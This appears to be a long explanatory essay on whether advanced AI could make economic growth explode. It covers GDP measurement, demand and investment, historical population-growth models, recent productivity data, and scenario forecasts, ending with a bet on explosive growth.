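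Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve in response. He notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Much recent progress has come from that stage. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress from around the time companies introduced models trained to reason at length. One of its four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

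The blogger nostalgebraist uses this history to question the claim that AI assistance caused the latest speed-up. A recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, compares individual companies on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic may therefore have gained from the same change in training a year later, rather than from AI agents that help write its code.

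## Demand, investment and the measurement of GDP

Automated factories and laboratories would raise the amount an economy can produce. But GDP measures what people buy, with each good weighted by how much they spend on it. Capacity could therefore grow much faster than GDP, either because spending shifts to goods that remain scarce or because some of the output has no buyers. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) identifies five assumptions behind forecasts of such growth, including that people keep spending on automated goods and that there are enough buyers for the output.

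### Weighting goods by spending

Nobody can add tonnes of steel to haircuts, so statisticians compute real GDP growth as an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighting each by its current share of spending:

g_Y = (share of good 1) × g_1 + (share of good 2) × g_2 + …

Suppose an economy makes two goods. Machines make the first, and its quantity grows by 50 percent a year. The second still needs people and grows by 2 percent. If people spend half their money on each, GDP grows by 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 2, or 26 percent. Once the automated good's share of spending has fallen to a tenth, GDP grows by 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2, or 6.8 percent, even though output of the automated good still grows by 50 percent a year.

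The automated good's share falls if its price drops faster than its quantity rises. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two goods, the share reaches a tenth in just under six years. By then the quantity of the automated good relative to the other has risen ninefold, but its relative price has fallen to 1/81 of its starting level. After twelve years, its share is 1 percent and GDP growth is 2.5 percent. If the elasticity were 2, the same ninefold increase would raise the share to three-quarters and GDP growth to 38 percent.

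In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asks whether total spending on computing rises or falls as computing gets cheaper. If it rises, computing could come to dominate the economy; if it falls, computing will matter less and less. Information technology's share of the economy has been roughly constant for decades, which suggests that computing is close to the boundary between these cases. But the share is small, which limits how much computing can add to overall growth. If computers account for 3 percent of spending, even 50 percent growth in computing adds only 1.5 percentage points to GDP growth.

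Statisticians could avoid the falling weights by valuing everything at the original prices. In the two-good example, they would then report growth of 45 percent after six years instead of 6.8 percent. But the higher figure would be misleading too, because they would be valuing each additional unit as highly as when the good was scarce. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of the oceans turning into orange juice. Output valued at the old price of juice would grow enormously, but people would gain only free orange juice.

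### New goods after full automation

In the two-good example, growth slows because one good still needs people. Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (February 2025) argues that measured growth could slow even if machines made everything. The advances that automate existing goods would also make new goods possible, and people might spend most of their money on new goods whose production grows slowly.

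In Trammell's illustration, each person's utility is

U = ln(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of two goods. Additional units of good 1 are worth less and less, while every unit of good 2 is worth the same. At first only good 1 exists, and its production grows by 2 percent a year. When x₁ reaches 1, an invention automates all production and makes good 2 possible. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year, continuously compounded. People put all the extra capacity into good 2, and GDP grows by 30 percent a year.

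After year 14, productivity in good 1 grows by 100 percent a year and productivity in good 2 stops growing. By then, people spend 1/67 of their money on good 1. That share stays constant because each doubling of the quantity halves the value of an additional unit. GDP therefore grows by 100/67 percent a year, or about 1.5 percent, which is slower than before automation.

If nobody had invented good 2, GDP growth would have risen to 100 percent. Yet people are better off with both goods. In year 14 their utility is about 66, compared with about 4 if they had only good 1, and it remains higher in every later year.

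A new good can also raise measured growth. If productivity in good 1 had stalled after year 14 while productivity in good 2 doubled each year, GDP would have grown by almost 100 percent a year, whereas without good 2 it would have stopped growing.

Trammell's later essay extends the argument to a long series of new goods. Copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are now practically free, but they add nothing to growth because readers spend their money on newer books. In a model of this pattern, productivity becomes infinite for one good after another, but GDP growth never changes because by then people have moved their spending to goods that are still scarce. New goods can also slow growth by spreading research more thinly, as in the pizzeria example.

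Despite these examples, Trammell accepts that GDP works well for comparing countries, or decades in the same country. It is much less reliable for comparing possible futures that contain different goods.

Trammell does not consider new goods a strong reason to expect slow growth. His central case for full automation is explosive growth, though he is very uncertain. He gives a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before GDP growth has risen more than tenfold. Including other ways measured growth might stay low, he puts the chance that it never exceeds ten times today's rate at about one half. Some of the fixed goods he has in mind, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, would limit GDP growth only because people spend money on them, so a ban on renting beaches would raise measured growth but make people worse off.

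The 2025 example also assumes that people consume everything they produce, but official GDP includes investment. If people spend half their income on new machines and the number of machines built rises by 30 percent a year, machines add 15 percentage points to GDP growth. New consumption goods could offset this only if they led people to invest much less.

### Who buys the output if wages disappear?

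A more familiar worry is that automation would take away the wages people use to buy things. Alex Imas examines this worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), starting with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Once machines catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

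Imas then puts numbers on a less extreme case. Workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each additional dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, an additional dollar of income leads to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 cents, of spending. Another 38 units of spending do not depend on income. Firms produce only what they can sell, so output is

Y = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI now cuts labour's share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Lower prices only raise spending that doesn't depend on income from 38 to 40, because people already have enough of most things. An additional dollar of income leads to less than 24 cents of spending, and output falls to 52. Spending that doesn't depend on income would have had to double from 38 to prevent any fall in output.

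In this version, whatever owners save drops out of the economy. Imas therefore adds investment, which initially makes up 15 percent of output. To keep output at 100 after the fall in wages, investment would have to exceed 50 percent. If firms cannot find enough profitable projects even at the lowest possible interest rate, output drops to about 37.

Imas nevertheless considers negative growth unlikely. Labour's share would probably fall more slowly and less far. Wealthy people have also kept finding new things to buy, such as air conditioning and international travel, and AI could add life extension or virtual reality. A government facing a collapse in spending would probably expand social insurance or distribute capital income long before output had halved. Imas still expects weak demand to hold growth below what models of production alone predict.

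*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, models another, slower way for output to shrink. Durable software competes with the programmers who would otherwise write new code. Wages fall, and since young people save out of wages, investment falls too. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then drops to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, the decline disappears. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have plenty of time to respond.

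### Investment as demand

The usual reply to the worry that lost wages will reduce demand is that firms can sell to investors as well as to consumers. If owners receive 100 units of income and spend 44 on consumption and 56 on robots and factories, firms sell all 100 units of output. Sales fall short only if owners try to save the 56 and nobody invests it.

Imas calls investment of more than half of output unrealistic unless profitable projects become much more common. But growth models with full automation predict roughly that. Households in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios invest 56 percent of output, because machines that can reproduce themselves earn a net return of 40 percent a year. With returns that high, interest rates would not need to be near zero to attract investment. The collapse Imas describes is therefore more plausible for AI that replaces office workers but can't build factories,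 since wages would then fall without a matching rise in investment opportunities.

Economic policy also affects whether investment makes up for lost consumption. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and owners save much of their income. If policy does not respond to automation, consumption falls, firms expect weak sales and invest less, and output drops. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption rises later because the increase in output outweighs the fall in workers' share of it. But the central bank may be unable to cut interest rates far enough, so Fornaro and Wolf also suggest subsidising employment.

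Investment by AI companies is already growing ahead of consumer demand. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* cites estimates that capital spending by the five largest data-centre operators will rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027, which would be about 19 percent of American private fixed investment. These companies expect customers to pay for the computing eventually, so their spending doesn't prove that an economy can grow indefinitely by building machines for more machines.

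Many growth projections do not address whether people will buy what the economy produces. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI automation, assumes that investment is chosen by a planner, who can order another factory without considering whether its products will sell. Its conclusion recommends studying a market economy next.

### When investment crowds out consumers

Even if investment replaces the missing consumption, companies may have less reason to innovate. The economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul makes this case in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, an October 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. The paper argues that automation raises the share of output that goes to investment, and that the smaller consumer market may no longer reward further innovation.

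Suppose an inventor earns 1 percent of consumer spending. Output is 100 and investment takes 20, so consumers spend 80 and the inventor earns 0.8. Automation then raises output to 150 and the investment share to 60 percent. Consumers now spend only 60, so the same invention earns 0.6, a quarter less than before, even though output has risen by half.

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) had presented simulations of the model in June. Production consists of many tasks, and AI can take over a growing share of them. The model separates workers from capital owners, who spend a smaller part of their income. Firms look ahead and pay to automate another task only if they expect to recover the cost. Depending on how far automation can go and how much innovation relies on consumers, the model produces one of four outcomes:

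| Scenario | Output growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2 percent a year | Falls less than in a demand bottleneck |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises permanently by a constant amount | Falls less than in a demand bottleneck |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below its historical trend | Falls, but less than with transformative AI |

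In a demand bottleneck, automation stalls because further inventions, though technically possible, would be unprofitable. The natural rate is roughly the interest rate that keeps demand in line with what the economy can produce. It rises at first both in a demand bottleneck and with transformative AI, so an early rise would be consistent with either path. The rate later falls below its starting level only in the bottleneck.

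The result depends on innovators selling to consumers. But an inventor of a better mining robot sells to mining companies, whose spending rises during an investment boom. If enough innovation is of this kind, the model produces accelerating growth instead. According to BIS, nobody can yet estimate with confidence how much innovators rely on consumer demand, how quickly competition reduces AI companies' profits, or how soon their products become obsolete.

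If consumers' share of output falls, the consumer market may shrink only briefly. In the example, if output then grew by 18 percent a year with the investment share constant, consumer spending would return to 80 in less than two years. For the bottleneck to last, the consumer share would have to keep falling, inventions would have to become more expensive as the economy grew, or firms would have to stop investing before the market recovered. The bottleneck matters mainly because it might prevent firms from ever automating everything. It doesn't directly affect an economy that has already done so, since such an economy can grow by copying existing machines.

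Firms may also not look ahead in the way the BIS model assumes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses firms that sell to each other's workers. If there are ten firms, one that replaces a worker saves the whole wage but bears only a tenth of the lost sales. In this model, firms therefore automate more than is best for them as a group, even though losing customers hurts them, and better AI makes the problem worse.

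### What owners would have to want

Investment can sustain growth only if people keep wanting more machines, or more of what the machines can make. A machine that produces 40 percent of its own value each year is useless to an owner who will never want more than ten fish and ten coconuts a day.

Owners may save to consume more later, as the saving rules in growth models assume, but this motive lasts only if they keep finding things to buy. They may also want to hold wealth for its own sake. Fornaro and Wolf assume this of their capitalists, citing evidence that it describes the saving of the richest 1 percent of Americans well. But a desire for wealth does not ensure growth, because the same capitalists help cause the slump when policy fails to respond. For the economy to grow, they have to put their savings into new machines, and firms have to expect those machines to earn a return.

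That expectation can be fragile when each robot factory's customers are other robot factories. Caballero, an economist at MIT, models an AI boom that depends on investors being too optimistic for a while. If they stay optimistic until enough capital is in place, the economy remains at the higher level even after asset prices fall. If they learn the truth before then, the transition fails. Competition can also drive investment beyond what returns justify. The BIS compares today's race between AI companies to the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom, both of which ended in recessions.

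An owner who wants to use the final product can invest without expecting to sell it. A government that wants a larger army or a base on the Moon can order the machines and use them itself. A company with its own mines, power stations and factories could do the same for a project its owners cared about.

Only some owners need to have ambitions of this kind, as with the patient minority in Mookherjee and Ray's model. Suppose that 1 percent of capital belongs to people who reinvest enough to make it grow by 18 percent a year, while everyone else maintains what they have. The first group would own half of all capital after about 28 years, and from then on the economy would grow by more than 9 percent a year.

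Growth would depend less on the ambitions of a few owners if ordinary people received part of the income from capital. Imas proposes a national investment fund with shares that nobody can sell. It would pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska's fund does from oil revenue. People without wages could still buy what the machines produced, and the fund could keep investing on their behalf.

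## Evidence from past growth, current data and forecasts

According to the theory, growth should accelerate when an economy can expand its own workforce and a larger workforce speeds up invention. Both conditions seem to have held for most of history, when population rose with output and more people had more ideas. If growth had not sped up over those millennia, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

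### When people were the reproducible factor

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models this period with land as the fixed factor, M, and population, L, as the reproducible one:

Y = A × L^α × M^(1−α)

When better technology raises income per person, families raise more children, until crowding on the land brings income back to its old level. Population therefore follows technology:

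L ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

The exponent is Solow's multiplier again, with people in place of machines. If land's share is a third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people.

Kremer also assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which makes growth hyperbolic even though the amount of land never changes.

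Kremer tested this prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, population growth was 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. Population size alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The last column of the table applies the rule of 0.52 points per billion.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth in the following period (% a year) | Growth according to the rule |
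|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The rule works well from 1500 to 1960 and badly before that. In 5000 BC, population grew about 13 times as fast as the rule implies, but the error is only 0.03 percentage points, which hardly affects a regression that also includes growth rates of 2 percent. In Kremer's own averages, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073 percent from then until 1600. Growth therefore accelerated before the industrial era, but it only doubled. The rule implies a 13-fold rise, because the average population was about 13 times as large in the later period.

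Kremer's other test uses regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. Larger regions held more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked boomerangs and bone needles. On Flinders Island, which covers only 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Technology in the five regions ranked in order of land area, which would have had a 1 in 120 chance of happening if size made no difference.

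The ranking is suggestive, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, plants and animals. The model fits the population densities less well than it fits the ranking. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer has to assume that people were about six times as inventive as the population regression implies, and the model then predicts only a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas.

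### How good are the ancient data?

Estimates of the world's population before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and later ones rest partly on Roman and Chinese censuses. Kremer points out that random errors in these estimates would hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster, not create it. If historians underestimate the population in one century, growth into the next looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly.

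A shared bias would be more serious, because historians may have filled gaps with their own ideas about how populations grow. Kremer finds no sign that his main source did this in a way that favours the model, and he gets similar results from three other sets of estimates. But long-run data sets are often based on one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) reports that Angus Maddison's widely used figures for the years before 1500 draw heavily on Kremer's main source. The economist Brad De Long built his estimates of world output on Kremer's population series. In a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, De Long cautions that agreement with other authorities does not make the estimates correct.

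We don't need precise figures to conclude that ancient growth was far slower than modern growth, since growth of even 0.5 percent a year would multiply a population by about 150 every thousand years. It is much harder to tell from the data whether growth rose smoothly with population or jumped a few times, for example with the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. A smooth relationship would support extrapolation into the future, while a few jumps would be little help in predicting when the next one might come.

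### From population to world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assumes a smooth relationship and applies it to the output of the whole world since 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks and a small constant term, the equation is

g_Y ∝ Y^B

Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by 46 percent, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In his model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

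The random shocks represent events such as an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years. They could prevent the explosion, but Roodman estimates the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69. That certainty comes from assuming that one equation has governed 12,000 years of history and will continue to. Roodman does not take the date literally. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could accelerate, or collapse if growth destroyed an essential resource.

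World growth has already fallen behind this pattern. Without shocks, output would become infinite in 1/(B × g_Y) years, so an explosion in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019. World output had actually taken 19 years to double, an average growth rate of 3.7 percent a year.

An older extrapolation failed more visibly. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 2026 the world has a little over 8 billion people, and the population is growing at a lower percentage rate than in 1960.

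### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell. Kremer's fuller model allows for this fall. In the model, families can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. Above some level of income, parents choose to have fewer children. In a post for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Roodman likewise writes that the old pattern "flipped" in the last century or so, with fewer births and higher living standards.

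Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that if ideas get harder to find, growth can accelerate only if population rises with output. This would explain why growth in the leading economies has not sped up since about 1880, because people there had fewer children as they got richer. The explanation came after the event, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. But it implies that AGI with capable robots would remove this obstacle to accelerating growth, because higher output could be used to build more robots.

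Roodman is less satisfied with this explanation. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. A rising share of people in research can explain this for a time, but it would be a coincidence if that rise offset slower population growth almost exactly for two centuries. Acceleration is easier to explain in theory than steady growth.

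The historical record gives a separate estimate of the returns to research, λ/β. With Kremer's more general research equation, population growth accelerates if λ/β exceeds land's share, 1−α, which is the same condition as for an automated economy. Combining the ancient pattern with modern growth rates, Kremer gets λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so the returns are 2, six times the economy-wide estimate of 1/3 discussed earlier. Much of the gap arises because Kremer measures research input by total population, which has grown slowly in modern times, whereas the lower estimate uses research effort, which has grown much faster. With a land share of 5 percent, growth in an automated economy would accelerate on either estimate, though much sooner on Kremer's.

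### Tests for an approaching acceleration

The economist William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether computing was already pushing the economy towards explosive growth. If it were, changes in several statistics should be visible before growth explodes. The table explains four of these signs and gives Nordhaus's results as Trammell and Korinek summarise them.

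| Sign | Why it would come with an acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital becomes a substitute for labour (σ above 1) | Adding machines no longer runs into a shortage of workers | They are still complements |
| The growth rate rises | This is the acceleration itself | No rise |
| Information technology makes up a fast-growing share of capital | Firms shift investment towards the machines that can replace other inputs | No steep rise |
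| Capital's share of income rises | Owners of machines receive what workers used to earn | Modest rises, with other likely causes |

Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has updated the analysis to 2025, in unpublished work, and that these conclusions did not change. The update also covers the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, and shows little sign of a growth explosion driven by capital goods. Because it is unpublished, nobody else can check how close any of the measures came to changing.

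The official US labour share has since fallen, reaching a record low in 2026. We would expect a fall from automation, though greater market power could also explain it.

Investment in AI is growing much faster than the economy, but from a small base. In 2024, American spending on information processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion, less than 2 percent of GDP. If this spending grew by 30 percent a year, it would at first add only about half a percentage point to GDP growth, and less if much of the equipment came from abroad. The largest data-centre operators now plan to spend enough to make the contribution bigger. That contribution would still come from demand for buildings and chips, and would not show that AI had made the rest of the economy more productive.

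GDP figures can also mislead in both directions. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP includes the huge spending on data centres, so it can overstate AI's immediate contribution. But companies often record the cost of training a model as a current expense rather than as investment, as they would for a factory, even if the model remains useful for years. GDP can therefore also understate AI's wider effect on productivity.

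### What weak growth can rule out

AI still does too little of the economy's work to have a clear effect on productivity data. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, estimates that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the tasks people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or about 1.4 percent of all work. If AI makes that work between 35 and 57 percent more productive, total factor productivity is only 0.25 to 0.4 percent higher. Spread over two or three years, such a gain would be too small to distinguish from the usual fluctuations.

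Ordinary growth today is good evidence that AI has not yet automated much of the economy, but far weaker evidence about what would happen if it did. Trammell and Korinek note that theories in which automated research sets off the acceleration predict very little warning in the usual economic statistics.

Growth driven by self-reproducing machines could also go unnoticed in GDP data for years. Suppose an automated sector starts at 0.01 percent of GDP and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Total growth would stay near 2 percent for the first five years and reach only 2.3 percent in the sixth, then rise to 4.1 percent in the ninth, 9.6 percent in the eleventh and 26 percent in the thirteenth.

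An industrial explosion would show up from the start in data on the robot and computer sector, so Trammell and Korinek's check on robot and computer supply chains is more informative than the GDP growth rate. Their check is evidence against an explosion already being under way in 2025, but not against one that begins when robots become more capable.

The argument from hidden growth also has a weakness, because if a theory predicts normal growth until shortly before the explosion, normal growth is not evidence for the theory either. Evidence then has to come from what AI systems can do, how widely firms use them and how fast robot production expands.

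### One model, three growth rates

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Most come from different models, which makes it hard to see why they disagree. Korinek and colleagues avoid this problem by running one model with three sets of assumptions, but they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

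| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
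| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Because the inputs multiply, moderate differences in each produce very different results. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect two and a half times as many tasks as in the modest one, people use it for three times the share of those tasks, and its effect on each is much greater.

Even in the extreme scenario, automated research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Research in the model still depends on physical tasks, and new ideas do not lead to further automation. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound.

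The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so people continue to do physical work. The 15 percent growth is therefore temporary. It comes from automating office work very quickly, and it ends for the same reason that the gain in Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive work happens only once. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because they leave out robotics.

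Investment matters nearly as much as AI's abilities. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would without AI, and GDP ends up 32 percent higher. The GDP gain would be 21 percent if the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, and 43 percent if investors supplied any amount of capital at today's rate of return.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations for AI in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and the middle half of answers implied between 3 and 10 percent. Few people have a considered view on growth rates, so the survey mainly shows that ordinary expectations about AI imply a large acceleration.

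The scenarios barely differ before 2028. Korinek and colleagues therefore think today's quiet labour market could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun.

### The amount of automation and its speed

In GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, growth is faster than in the extreme scenario for a similar amount of automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. The result surprised Epoch AI's researchers, who had expected such rapid growth only closer to full automation.

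The task model from the section on human labour helps explain how partial automation could do this. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, machines are unlimited and workers can switch tasks, automating 30 percent of today's human work would double the ceiling on output. The growth rate this allows depends on how quickly the work is automated. It would be about 7 percent a year if automation took ten years, and about 20 percent if it took four.

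Some more cautious forecasts assume nearly as much automation as the extreme scenario. Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), includes a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, close to the 30 percent of tasks in the extreme scenario. Yet Goldman Sachs expected it to add only about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The bank spreads the change over a decade, while most of the change in the extreme scenario happens within about two years. In the extreme scenario, AI also more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects.

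The speed of automation also explains most of the gap between the extreme scenario and the slow projection by Jones and Tonetti. Jones co-wrote both. The slow projection continues a trend in which the share of tasks that people do shrinks by 1.7 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, that share shrinks by almost 9 percent a year between mid-2026 and 2030.

GATE may also overstate growth because the planner that sets investment in the model doesn't need to find customers. The gap between GATE's forecasts and more cautious ones therefore depends partly on whether private firms would invest as much as the planner does.

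### The case against double-digit growth

Several people in the AI industry expect faster growth than in any of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Moll and Imas cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within a decade, and an Anthropic researcher's advice to plan for repeated doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which they interpret as growth of 100 percent a year. Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are improving explosively and that standard theory permits such growth. But they consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent, slightly below the Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario, as a more reasonable baseline.

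They suggest starting with the level of income people expect and working out the growth rate it implies. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This helps catch careless forecasts, but our sense of how rich people could plausibly become is based on an economy that still needed workers.

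Average growth rates can also hide a late acceleration. If income grew by 2 percent a year for ten years, it would then have to grow by 10.4 percent a year for five years to double within 15. Someone who expects income to double by 2041 may therefore be expecting double-digit growth without realising it.

For growth to reach double digits, Moll and Imas argue, five assumptions all have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
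2. People keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, instead of shifting to services that need people or to scarce physical goods.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy a large amount of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If each of the five had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five would hold is only 33 percent. But they are not independent, because robots that could do any physical job would both speed up automation and leave fewer services that need people.

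The fifth assumption is not necessary for double-digit growth. Korinek and Suh's simulated economy grows by 18 percent a year after full automation with no technical progress, and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from research. Faster research would make double-digit growth more likely and help sustain it, but an economy whose machines can quickly build more machines can grow that fast without it.

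Cyberattacks would have to cause enormous and repeated losses to hold growth below 10 percent by themselves. In an AK economy growing by 18 percent a year, attacks that destroyed 5 percent of capital every year would reduce growth to 13 percent if people kept saving the same share of output. Attacks could do more harm by making firms afraid to give important work to AI, which would slow automation.

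The first three assumptions are much harder to dismiss, and the first depends most on the date. Even if AI could do all cognitive work by 2030, firms would still have to reorganise, regulators would have to approve new uses, and somebody would have to build the robots. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is compatible with the thesis that growth would accelerate once machines could do all the work, as long as machines gain that ability late or their use spreads slowly.

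Moll has bet money on the forecast. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and four others agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. This means a rebound from a recession would not count. The calculation counts only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

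MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. His side would win by early 2030 under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, because its 15.4 percent growth rate is logarithmic, equal to about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. If growth peaked at 12 percent, Moll would win the bet, but his and Imas's forecast would be wrong.
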